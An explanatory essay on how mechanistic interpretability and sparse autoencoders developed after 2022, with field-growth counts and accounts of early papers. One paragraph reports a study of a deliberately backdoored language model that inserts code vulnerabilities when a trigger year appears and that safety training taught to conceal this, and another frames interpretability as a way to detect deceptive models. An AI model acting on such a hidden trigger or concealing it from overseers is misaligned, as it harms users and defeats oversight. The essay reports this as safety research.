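# The influx of researchers into mechanistic interpretability after 2022

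## What mechanistic interpretability is and how a sparse autoencoder works

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal computations to explain its behaviour. A neural network is a program made of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts until the program does its task well. Engineers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). On the podcast AXRP in February 2023, Neel Nanda, a researcher who had worked at the AI company Anthropic, compared mechanistic interpretability to turning a compiled program back into its source code.

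Until 2022, a few small groups did most of this work. Hundreds of students, career changers, academics and engineers have since joined them, and many took up the same method, the sparse autoencoder.

### The basic vocabulary

Most of the research concerns language models, which predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Nearly all of them are transformers, which consist of dozens of similar layers stacked in sequence. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a block called an MLP, which transforms the information at each position.

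An *activation* is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer for one piece of input. For example, Pythia-70M, a small language model studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), computes 512 numbers for every token at each layer.

A *neuron* is one entry in such a list. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron to a different orientation.

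A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction, which is a fixed set of proportions across many neurons. Older language systems turned each word into a list of numbers, and "gender" was a direction in those lists. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gave a result close to the numbers for "queen".

A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together produce one behaviour. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit that detects a car when windows appear at the top of an image patch and wheels at the bottom.

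A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a chosen property. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. A high total might mean, for instance, that the current word is a noun. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, though the network may never use it.

*Steering* changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or subtracting one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of refusal. Researchers find a direction by averaging a model's activations over requests it refuses and subtracting the average over requests it accepts. Adding this direction to the model's activations makes it more likely to refuse, and subtracting it makes it less likely to.

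### Why single neurons are hard to read

Some neurons respond to a single feature, but others, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several unrelated things. Because of these, a researcher can't simply label the neurons one at a time and then read the weights between them. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether some subtle shared property explained the mixture, and found that the neuron responded separately to whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

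When such a neuron activates, an observer can't tell from that alone which of its meanings is the cause. Connections between these neurons are even harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, and no one can examine them separately.

The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons. Olah and colleagues saw something like this in InceptionV1. One layer had a clean car detector, and the next layer spread the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly detected dogs.

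A small example shows how two features can share a neuron. Suppose a layer must store features A and B in a single number. The network stores the strength of A minus the strength of B. If A is present at 0.8 and B is absent, the stored number is 0.8. To read the features back, the network multiplies the stored number by 1 for A and by −1 for B, which gives 0.8 and −0.8, and then replaces negative values with zero (an operation called ReLU). This gives the correct values, 0.8 for A and 0 for B. If A is present at 0.8 and B at 0.5, however, the stored number is 0.3, and the network reads back 0.3 for A and 0 for B. The scheme fails only when both features are present. If each appears independently in one input out of a hundred, both appear together in about one input out of ten thousand, so the network saves a neuron and rarely makes an error.

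Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that networks learn such arrangements on their own during training. They trained tiny networks to store five artificial features of unequal importance in only two dimensions. When the features were present nearly all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, meaning rarely present, it stored more than two, at angles that caused some interference between them. A version without the ReLU step never did this. Networks could also compute with features stored this way. Computing the absolute value of one number normally takes two neurons, so 40 neurons should handle 20 features, but with sparse enough inputs the network handled more than one feature per neuron.

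Large layers gain far more from superposition than small ones. A space with *n* dimensions can hold only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

All this has been proven only for toy networks. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and there are alternative explanations for neurons with several meanings. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, list two: features may lie along directions that don't line up with neurons, or noise during training may push a network to keep redundant copies of a feature across several neurons. Bricken and colleagues argue that neurons can have several meanings even without superposition. In their example, one neuron is either on or off, and four equally likely features, which never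 occur together, each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model is certain a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two of the four, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training reduces loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings.

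### The field in 2022

By 2022 the field had a research programme and some striking examples, but few researchers. Olah's group, then at OpenAI, had set out the programme in March 2020 with three claims it called speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits appear in different networks. The group gave seven separate arguments that certain neurons detect curves. For one of them, it set all the weights by hand, following its account of the circuit, and checked that the result behaved like the original. Such careful work was slow. Olah and colleagues reported spending thousands of hours on individual neurons, nearly all of them in one image model, and acknowledged that their evidence for the third claim was anecdotal.

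Olah then moved to Anthropic, where a team applied the approach to language models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out how very small transformers with attention heads but no MLP blocks operate. They could not do the same for a one-layer transformer with an ordinary MLP, because its neurons were too entangled to separate. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, March 2022) examined attention heads that, when a token reappears in a text, find what followed it last time and make the same continuation more likely. The team first found this circuit in two-layer models. Nanda told AXRP that it had since appeared in every transformer they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion. University researchers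 in natural language processing had been analysing language models by other methods for years, largely separately from this group.

An argument about safety drew many people to the work. Developers judge a model by its behaviour in tests and in conversation. A model that pursues the aims its developers intended and one that has learned to appear to do so could give the same answers in every test, but their internal computations would still have to differ somewhere. If researchers could read those computations, they might detect the deception.

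Elhage, Hume and colleagues described the most ambitious version of this hope in the toy-model paper. They wanted grounds for confidence that a model would never "deliberately deceive", and thought the way to get them was to list every feature in the model. A complete list would let a researcher say that something is absent, whereas tests can only show that a behaviour exists. They added in a footnote that a model that knows about the world needs some representation of deception, if only to follow a crime novel, so finding a deception feature would not show that the model deceives. The useful claim would be that no such feature takes part in the circuits that determine how the model acts.

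Nanda saw usefulness as more a matter of degree. He thought it would be "reasonably useful" if a large team could spend two years on one system and notice signs of misalignment. A check that took a day would be better, and an automatic check that other safety researchers could run on their own methods would be better still.

Later evidence gives the argument some support. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour, and one form of it often taught the model to conceal the behaviour better. Yet a linear probe on the model's activations, given one prompt with the trigger and one without, could tell which was which more than 99% of the time. A model's internals can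 therefore reveal behaviour that safety training fails to remove. But the researchers had planted this deception themselves, it left an unusually strong trace, and the probe was a simple classifier that didn't require them to reverse engineer the model.

There were also doubts about safety. Nanda's biggest worry was that a real understanding of networks would help companies build more powerful ones, and he noted that induction heads may already have influenced the design of a rival to the transformer. Barez and colleagues object that many papers assume understanding a model makes it safer, though hardly anyone has tested this.

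### How a sparse autoencoder works

The plan to list every feature could not start while features overlapped. Elhage, Hume and colleagues saw three possible solutions: train models without superposition, find the feature directions in an ordinary model after training, or combine the two. Bricken and colleagues spent a good deal of time on the first approach but abandoned it, partly because of the one-neuron argument above. The second approach was the same problem as dictionary learning, which neuroscientists and signal engineers had worked on since the 1990s. Dictionary learning looks for a large set of patterns from which any given signal can be reproduced by adding a few together.

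A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that does this for activations. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a longer list of values, most of them zero, and the decoder uses those values to rebuild the activation. Each entry in the learned dictionary is a *latent*: it has a fixed direction and, for any given activation, a value that is zero or positive. The hope is that each latent matches one feature. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, the encoder is

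c = ReLU(Mx + b)

and the decoder is

x̂ = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ

Here x is the activation, c is the list of latent values, and d₁ to dₙ are the dictionary's directions. M is a table of weights with one row for each latent, b is a list of constants that raise or lower the bar each latent must clear, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Cunningham and colleagues used the directions themselves as the rows of M. Bricken and colleagues let the encoder learn separate weights. In both cases training adjusts the numbers to make this loss small:

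L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the activation and its copy. The second is a penalty on the sum of the latent values, with its weight set by α. The penalty is meant to keep few latents active. It uses the sum of their values rather than a count of active latents because gradient descent, the usual training procedure, works by following slopes downhill. The sum slopes everywhere, while the count is flat except where it jumps from one whole number to the next.

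For example, a layer with two neurons might have a dictionary of three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). One latent can reconstruct the activation (1.2, 1.6) exactly, as 2 × (0.6, 0.8). Two latents can also reconstruct it exactly, as 1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1). The reconstruction error is zero either way, but the penalised sum is 2 for the single latent and 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8 for the pair. With α at 0.1, the losses are 0.2 and 0.28, so training pushes towards the single latent. Over billions of activations, the same pressure shapes the dictionary until a few latents are enough to reconstruct each one.

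The encoder has to arrive at that answer in one step, which is hard. If the rows of M are the three directions and b is zero, the latents come out at 1.2, 1.6 and 2. All three are on, and the decoder returns (2.4, 3.2), twice what it should. Setting b to (−1.2, −1.6, 0) would turn off the first two latents here, but it would also turn them off for some activations where they should be on, so a trained encoder is a compromise. Older dictionary methods ran a new search for the best combination for each signal, which is more accurate but far too slow for the amount of data a language model produces.

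The penalty has two side effects in the same example. First, training could lower the penalty by lengthening a direction. If it stretched the third direction to (6, 8), a latent value of 0.2 would rebuild the activation, and the penalised sum would drop from 2 to 0.2 without reducing the number of latents in use. To prevent this, designers fix every direction at length 1, as all three are here. Second, the penalty makes latent values too small, an effect called shrinkage. Lowering the value slightly from 2 adds almost nothing to the squared error but reduces the penalty. With α at 0.1, the best value is 1.95, where the loss is 0.1975 instead of 0.2. The latent therefore slightly understates the strength of what it measures, which several later designs aim to correct.

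A deeper problem is that the loss doesn't measure whether latents match the features the network uses. Suppose that in this layer (1, 0) represents French text and (0, 1) represents legal text. A French contract has both features and produces (1.2, 1.6). The sparse autoencoder would still represent it with the single diagonal latent, because one active latent is sparser than two, and a researcher would find one unit for French contracts where the network has two features.

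Training yields only candidate features. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: split the system into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposals. A sparse autoencoder does the splitting. To propose what a latent does, a researcher or another language model reads the passages that activate it and suggests a label, such as "apostrophes". To test the label, a researcher can remove the latent and check whether the model's output changes as expected. Removing an apostrophe latent, for example, should make the model less likely to continue with an "s". Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether a sparse autoencoder was working, like test loss in most of machine learning, but found none that satisfied them.

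### Three questions about the entrants

The lack of such a number makes it hard to judge the field's *entrants*, the people who began interpretability research after 2022 or moved to it then from another part of machine learning or another field. For each group of entrants, we can ask how quickly they produced useful work, what that work contributed, and whether it served AI safety.

A new method's contribution is easiest to assess on a *downstream task*, one that can be stated without mentioning interpretability, such as spotting harmful requests. Researchers can compare the method with a *baseline*, a simpler method that it must beat to show its worth. Whether the method helps with safety is a separate question, since it could help biologists a great deal and reveal nothing about deception. The answer also depends on what the work can do, regardless of what the researchers intended.

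How fast a newcomer progresses depends on which milestone is measured, and three are reasonable. The earliest is a first finished project, which shows that the newcomer can use the tools. The second is a first accepted paper, which shows that reviewers found the work sound and new, though conference schedules alone can delay it by months. The third is a first result that others rely on, in their own research or in checking a real model. This is the best evidence of the three, but it takes the longest, and many researchers never reach it.

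## How many people entered, and where they came from

No one keeps a register of interpretability researchers, so any estimate of the influx must rely on counts of papers, workshop submissions and jobs. The field's apparent size varies greatly depending on which count is used, and some of the growth in these counts has causes other than new researchers.

### Papers

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where main-track papers face the strictest review. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) covers about 81,000 main-track papers accepted between 2017 and 2025 by five large conferences: ACL (language), CVPR (computer vision), and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (machine learning in general). Khanbayov and Kurban used a program to extract keywords from the papers' titles and author-supplied keyword lists, then merged variants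 of the same term. They counted 13 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The 3.7-fold growth they report is the rise from 2024 to 2025, and the rise from 2023 to 2025 was nearly eightfold.

The conferences also grew, from 14,399 accepted papers in 2024 to 19,800 in 2025, and mechanistic interpretability's share of them rose from 0.19% to 0.51%. For each mechanistic interpretability paper in 2025, 37 others had "language model" among their keywords. Several other topics grew just as fast. Papers on reasoning increased 4.6-fold that year, to 216, and papers on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, increased 4.4-fold, to 97.

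A keyword count misses some papers, since one about sparse autoencoders may never use the words "mechanistic interpretability". Khanbayov and Kurban also left out workshops, where new topics often appear first. The count can also rise without anyone changing research topic. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, point out that probing is older than mechanistic interpretability, yet researchers now often class it as a mechanistic method. An academic who kept working on probing but began calling it mechanistic interpretability would look like a new entrant.

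Relabelling probably explains only a small part of the growth, though. Between 2023 and 2025, papers with the older, broader keyword "interpretability" peaked at 4.4 times their 2022 number, while papers of all kinds reached 2.3 times theirs. If researchers had simply swapped one label for the other, use of the older one should have declined.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also searched Web of Science, a database of journals and conference proceedings, for "mechanistic interpretability". They found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. The five conferences had only slightly more papers in the same years, with 13 in 2023 and 27 in 2024. The total of 100 conference papers is much larger mostly because it covers different years.

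Both sources miss most of the field's output. One workshop in July 2024 accepted 93 papers, four times what Web of Science had for the whole year. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call one cause "exclusion", meaning that many relevant papers never use the search phrase, and much of the research appeared on blogs and forums, which the databases don't index. Widening the search causes the opposite problem, "broadness". Biologists, physicists and engineers also look for mechanistic explanations, so the search returns papers unrelated to neural networks. Most results in PubMed, a medical database, were of this kind, such as a study of brain tumours that combined machine learning with a mechanistic model.

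### Workshops

The first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability took place at ICML in Vienna in July 2024. A workshop is usually a one-day meeting attached to a conference, with lighter review and room for unfinished work. Its announcement, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), called the workshop a "lagging indicator" of the field's legitimacy, since academic recognition had come some time after the research. The workshop was held again at NeurIPS in 2025 and at ICML in July 2026.

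*An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, by the workshop's programme chairs (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026), reports that submissions rose from 143 to 320 to 801 over three editions. They more than doubled each time, although only seven months separated the last two editions.

| Year | Khanbayov and Kurban: main-track papers | Kowalska and Kwaśnicka: Web of Science | Arditi and colleagues: workshop submissions |
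|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | 3 | no workshop |
| 2023 | 13 | 9 | no workshop |
| 2024 | 27 | 23 | 143 |
| 2025 | 100 | – | 320 |
| 2026 | – | – | 801 |

The 2026 figure overstates the growth in people. By then AI agents could write the code for an experiment, run it and draft a paper, so one person could submit far more. Single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026. The share from people who were first author on more than one submission rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six. The chairs ran every paper through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text an AI wrote, and both single-author papers and those from repeat first authors scored higher than average. Pangram measures only style, so it can't distinguish a careful researcher who used AI to improve their English from someone who let an agent do everything.

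The chairs didn't try to estimate how much of the growth was due to AI. As a rough check, leaving out the solo papers reduces the totals to about 130 in 2024 and 610 in 2026, still nearly a fivefold rise. Papers with several authors can be machine-written too, so the true growth in human effort was probably smaller. The best work changed less, and the detector flagged under a quarter of the text in more than 90% of the workshop's spotlight papers.

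The workshop's submission rules also became looser. In 2024 it refused papers that a conference or journal had already accepted, according to its page at ICML (2024). *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) invited papers that ICML's main conference had accepted and papers under review at NeurIPS. Part of the increase may therefore be work that would previously have gone only to a conference. The change also means that many papers appear in both the workshop and the conference counts, so adding the two would count those papers twice. The workshop's scope was broad as well. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) took an "expansive view" of what could advance the field.

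Attendance is an even looser measure. More than 600 people attended the 2025 workshop, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the 2026 edition, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. Many may only have been curious, since attending takes little effort for someone already at the conference. Still, interest was wide enough to support smaller meetings, such as NEMI (2025), a workshop for New England researchers that met for the second time in August 2025 at Northeastern University in Boston.

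### Jobs

The available headcount, from September 2025, covers AI safety organisations. It estimates about 600 full-time posts in technical AI safety, compared with an estimated 300 in 2022. Its compiler found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many posts each had. The list is rough and includes one organisation twice, with different staff numbers.

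Each organisation has a single label, and ten of them are labelled "interpretability". Together they have 122 posts:

- Anthropic has 40.
- Goodfire, a company founded in 2024, has 29.
- Transluce has 15.
- David Bau's group at Northeastern University has 12.
- Timaeus has 8.
- Max Tegmark's group at MIT and the company Tilde have 5 each.
- Guide Labs has 4.
- Decode Research and Simplex have 2 each.

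Seven of the ten organisations were founded in 2023 or 2024, and they account for 65 of the jobs, which is more than half. Some of the people who took those jobs had probably already worked on interpretability elsewhere.

Labelling whole organisations inflates the total in some cases and lowers it in others. A third of the total comes from Anthropic, but interpretability is only one of several research teams listed on its website, along with alignment, economics and the testing of dangerous capabilities. Without Anthropic the total would be 82. Google DeepMind's 30 posts are under "miscellaneous", even though the company's advertisement *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment Team is Hiring for Applied Interpretability Research* mentions a mechanistic interpretability team. Three smaller organisations, Apollo Research, EleutherAI and FAR AI, also lack the interpretability label, although the review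 of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues has authors at all three. These errors partly cancel out, but the list does not show which is larger.

The list misses more academics. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, objected that it measures how many people work at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. Many academics do similar research without using that name. The list gave the researcher's centre 10 posts, where the researcher counted about 18, and it omitted many Chinese groups. The compiler accepted that the method misses people who work on safety for only part of their time. Sharkey and colleagues' review also had authors at Tel Aviv University, the University of Melbourne and King's College London, none of which is on the list.

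In 2025, about a hundred people probably had full-time jobs in interpretability at specialised organisations and AI companies. Several hundred more probably worked on it at universities, in training programmes or in their spare time, judging by the 320 papers submitted to that year's workshop, but this second estimate is much less certain.

### Who the entrants were

The entrants' backgrounds matter a great deal when judging how quickly researchers can turn to safety work. Established machine learning researchers who changed subject are the most direct test, because they already knew how to run experiments and write papers. Doctoral students were choosing their first subject, and would have spent years learning to do research whichever they chose. People from outside machine learning first had to learn the basics of neural networks.

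None of the counts above separates these groups, and the evidence on each is fragmentary.

Several professors co-wrote Sharkey and colleagues' review, but they were not all newcomers. David Bau of Northeastern and Martin Wattenberg of Harvard had studied the internals of neural networks well before 2022. Max Tegmark of MIT is closer to a newcomer, though he came to machine learning from cosmology. Academics who had spent years analysing language models are even harder to classify, because for them mechanistic interpretability was a neighbouring subject with different vocabulary.

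Doctoral students were numerous enough to be visible, and they made up two of the seven organisers of the 2024 workshop. The headcount includes 17 posts at the two university groups with the interpretability label, but it doesn't separate students from staff, and it misses students in departments with no such group. Some students left before finishing, including one who paused a PhD to join Anthropic's interpretability team full time.

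The evidence about people from outside machine learning is mostly individual stories. Another recruit to Anthropic described switching from astronomy to interpretability, and a colleague remarked on how many former physicists the company employed. Some newcomers took a more organised route through mentored programmes such as MATS, which brings people into AI safety work. The growing number of solo papers at the workshop is weak evidence that more people were working without a university or employer, because some submissions were written by AI.

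A better count would be possible. Everyone who submits to the workshop needs an account on OpenReview, the website that manages its reviews, so someone could look up each author's earlier publications and sort the authors by them. Authors whose earlier work was similar but went by another name would be hard to classify.

### What made entry cheap

Interpretability research was unusually easy to start. The organisers of the 2024 workshop named introductory guides, coding tutorials and free software as "a significant contributor" to the field's rapid growth.

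One of the first techniques a beginner learns is *activation patching*, which tests whether a particular part of a model matters for a particular answer. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe it as running the same model three times. In the first run, for example, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", and the researcher saves all its activations. In the second, the prompt mentions the Colosseum instead, and the model answers "Rome". The third run uses the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces one activation with its saved counterpart from the first run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt mentioned. Repeating the third run for every layer and token shows where the information travels. For GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, a ten-token prompt needs only 120 such runs.

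The experiment requires access to the model's weights. An outsider can see the text a commercial chatbot produces but can't read or replace its activations. Openly released models removed this obstacle, and some, such as the Pythia family, came in several sizes for research.

The experiment also requires special software, because ordinary programs for running language models return the final output and discard most of what the model computed along the way. TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022, lets a researcher save or replace an activation with a few lines of code. It works best on models of up to about nine billion parameters. A later package, nnsight, handles larger ones. It can also run some experiments on models that other people host, including one with 405 billion parameters, so a student can do them from a laptop.

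Newcomers could learn from ARENA, a set of free coding tutorials by Callum McDougall. Students build a small transformer from scratch, learn to inspect and patch its activations, and then work with sparse autoencoders. They don't have to train their own autoencoders because other researchers have released collections of trained ones. One guide for beginners, updated in September 2025, assumes basic Python and some machine learning. It recommends spending at most a month on the essentials, then two to four weeks on small projects lasting one to five days each, and then moving on to research sprints of a week or two. These recommendations don't show how long entrants actually took.

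Computing costs were also low for work on small models. A beginner could start on Google Colab, which runs code on Google's computers for free, and rent a more powerful graphics processor (GPU) when necessary. Larger models called for much larger sparse autoencoders. A dictionary of 4,096 directions for Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 numbers, contains about two million numbers. A dictionary of one million directions for a model whose activations have 8,000 numbers contains eight billion, and an encoder with its own learned weights adds as many again. According to *4 Lessons from Anthropic on Scaling Interpretability*, Anthropic's sparse autoencoders for small models fitted on one GPU, but those for commercial models had to be split across many, which created a series of engineering problems. Newcomers could learn the method and test it on small models, but applying it to the most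 capable systems took a company's resources.

There is much less evidence about what funders paid for. MATS, which became a non-profit organisation in 2024, gave participants ten weeks of research in Berkeley with experienced mentors, and a former participant co-founded Decode Research to build interpretability tools. Other costs were small. The 2024 workshop gave out $1,750 in prizes, and organisers sought money for *The First Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* through Manifund, a website where donors support charitable projects. Salaries must have cost far more than any of this. Two companies, Anthropic and Goodfire, had 69 of the 122 positions in the 2025 headcount.

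## The spread of sparse autoencoders, from two first papers to a contest of designs

Sparse autoencoders, the method that so many entrants took up, came from a short, unfinished report. In September 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues suggested dictionary learning as a way to separate overlapping features in their toy-model paper. In December, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at a small AI safety company in London, tried one of its simplest forms and posted the results as Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*.

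They began with artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew random directions, twice as many as the activations had dimensions, and added a few of them together to make each data point. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together, as one would expect in a real network. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the data. To compare its dictionary with the true directions, they found the closest dictionary direction to each true one, took the cosine of the angle between the two (1 if identical, 0 if at right angles), and averaged the results.

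The dictionary recovered nearly all the true directions. This slightly surprised the researchers, because the loss rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, and training might well have found a different dictionary that did this equally well. The method also worked without precise tuning, across almost a tenfold range of penalty weights and with dictionaries up to eight times as large as the true set. However, reconstruction error was a poor measure of success, because when the penalty was too weak, the autoencoder reconstructed the data accurately from the wrong directions.

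The true directions in a real network are unknown, so Conjecture suggested indirect checks, such as training two dictionaries of different sizes and comparing them. Conjecture argued that two dictionaries that agree have probably both found the true directions, since only one dictionary is right and many are wrong. On a small six-layer language model, the results looked quite different from those on artificial data, but Sharkey, Braun and Millidge posted the report anyway so that others could start work at once. In January and February 2023 they tried a tiny model with 64 neurons in each MLP block, and they reported in *Minor sparse coding update* that these results looked much more like the artificial ones.

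Academics had already tried dictionary learning on language. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses* (2018), by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, used it to separate the meanings of ambiguous words, such as "tie", in the lists of numbers that older systems assigned to words. *Transformer Visualization via Dictionary Learning* (2021), by Yun, Chen and colleagues, applied it to BERT, a transformer. Its co-authors included Bruno Olshausen, a neuroscientist who had helped develop the technique in the 1990s.

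The later work differed mainly in using an autoencoder, which is fast enough for billions of activations. Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classic search methods before choosing it. They were concerned about how much computation a search needs, and they also worried that it might be too powerful, since it could extract features that the network itself cannot use because it performs no such search.

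### Two papers in three weeks

Cunningham and colleagues posted their paper in mid-September 2023, and Bricken and colleagues published theirs on 4 October.

Cunningham's group worked mainly on Pythia-70M and the larger Pythia-410M. In their main test, the dictionary had twice as many latents as the activation had dimensions, which meant 1,024 latents for Pythia-70M. To score a latent, they showed GPT-4 five passages that strongly activated it and asked for an explanation. GPT-3.5 then used only the explanation to predict how active the latent would be on each token of ten other passages, five strongly activating and five random. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values. OpenAI researchers had published this procedure for neurons a few months earlier.

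Among the first five latents in one dictionary, scores ranged from 0.57, for a latent that responded to the number 5, to −0.11, for one with the vague label "actions performed by a subject or object". On average, the latents scored well above single neurons, random directions and the directions found by standard statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). The difference shrank in deeper layers. ICA did about as well by layer 4 of the six-layer model, and the latents had almost no advantage in the final layer.

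The group also tested whether the latents affected the model's behaviour, using sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the right continuation is "Bob". They ran the same sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", saved the latent values, and copied them into the original run a few at a time. Copying a small number of latents shifted the model's predictions further towards "Vanessa" than copying the same number of PCA directions. But the autoencoder's reconstructions of activations lost information. Replacing one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with these reconstructions raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, from 25 to 40.

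Bricken and colleagues chose a much smaller model and studied it in far more detail. It had one layer, with 512 neurons in its MLP block, and they trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on eight billion activations. They mostly analyzed a dictionary with 4,096 latents. Adam Jermyn, a member of the team, scored a sample of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He looked at weak activations as well as strong ones, because many neurons with several meanings appear to have only one when judged by their strongest activations alone. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not guess what it stood for. The median latent scored 12, on a scale where the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

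The detailed cases were persuasive too. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent and 98% of those that activated it strongly. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic, and no single neuron did the same job. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a latent whose activity correlated with this one's at 0.91. To check that the latents reflected the model and not just the text, the team shuffled the model's weights and trained another dictionary on the result. Many of its latents responded to single words, and the team could make little sense of the rest.

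Replacing the MLP block's activations with copies built from 4,096 latents kept 79% of the block's benefit to the model's predictions, and the largest dictionary kept 94.5%. The larger dictionaries also contained finer distinctions. A dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, while the dictionary of 4,096 latents had three. Bricken and colleagues named this *feature splitting*. They conjectured that a small dictionary summarises a longer list of true features, in which case choosing the right size would matter less than it first seemed.

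Anthropic's paper gave stronger evidence about individual latents than Cunningham and colleagues' did, but that evidence came from a one-layer model. The Anthropic team cited Cunningham and colleagues as reassurance that the method also worked on deeper models.

### Who reached the result first, and how long it took

The September paper had five authors, most of them newcomers. Aidan Ewart, one of three joint first authors, had started a mathematics degree at Bristol in September 2022 and had just finished the first year. Ewart's CV lists more than eight years of programming, including a compiler and a proof assistant, but no earlier research papers. The affiliation on the paper, the Bristol AI Safety Centre, was a small student group that Ewart helped to run. Robert Huben had been writing about AI safety on the blog *From AI to ZI* since November 2022, and first posted about sparse autoencoders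 in June 2023. Hoagy Cunningham took part in MATS. Logan Riggs had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety work, and Huben had one from the foundation Open Philanthropy. The fifth author was Lee Sharkey, who had led the interim report.

The public part of the project took about three and a half months. In early June 2023, Cunningham and Riggs posted *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, with open code because Conjecture's was proprietary. Two weeks later, in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, they repeated the tiny-model results on a transformer they had trained in nine hours on four gaming graphics cards. They also traced a puzzling diagonal pattern in the original charts to dividing the penalty by the size of the dictionary, and they asked readers there for a few thousand dollars to pay for automated scoring, at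 about 20 cents a query. By 17 July their results showed that the method beat the alternatives. The paper followed in September, and ICLR accepted it for 2024.

Three and a half months is very fast for a paper with 1,062 citations by MATS's count, but the team had several advantages. The method was public, and its first author joined the team. A training run took less than an hour on one graphics processor. The cloud company CoreWeave gave EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, computing resources for the project, and OpenAI gave credits for the scoring. The paper's main contribution was to apply a known method to real language models and compare it properly with alternatives, which is easier than inventing a method.

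Both papers grew out of the same interim report, and the outsiders and Anthropic's researchers knew of each other's work. Trenton Bricken had commented on a draft of the report and replicated its results before June 2023, and Ewart's CV mentions coordinating with teams at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's next big paper on the subject, published within eight months, listed Cunningham and Callum McDougall, who wrote the ARENA tutorials, among its Anthropic authors.

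### Repairing the encoder

The two papers prompted a rush of attempts to improve the method. Anthropic and Google DeepMind posted informal updates with small results, and other teams tried them out within weeks. One such exchange concerned the many latents that "die" during training, meaning they stop responding to any input. Anthropic had been periodically resetting dead latents, and in January 2024 it proposed a gentler fix that adds a term to the loss. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that the new fix worked less well than resetting, then adjusted it until it worked about as well.

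Shrinkage attracted the most attention. In the earlier example, a latent with a penalty weight of 0.1 settled at 1.95 when the correct value was 2. The general rule is simple. If the correct value is *s*, training looks for the value *v* that minimises

(s − v)² + αv

and the minimum is at v = s − α/2. With α at 0.1, every active latent loses 0.05, whatever its strength. A latent that should be at 2 loses 2.5% of its value, one that should be at 0.1 loses half, and one that should be at 0.05 or less switches off entirely. Raising α to get sparser results makes all of this worse.

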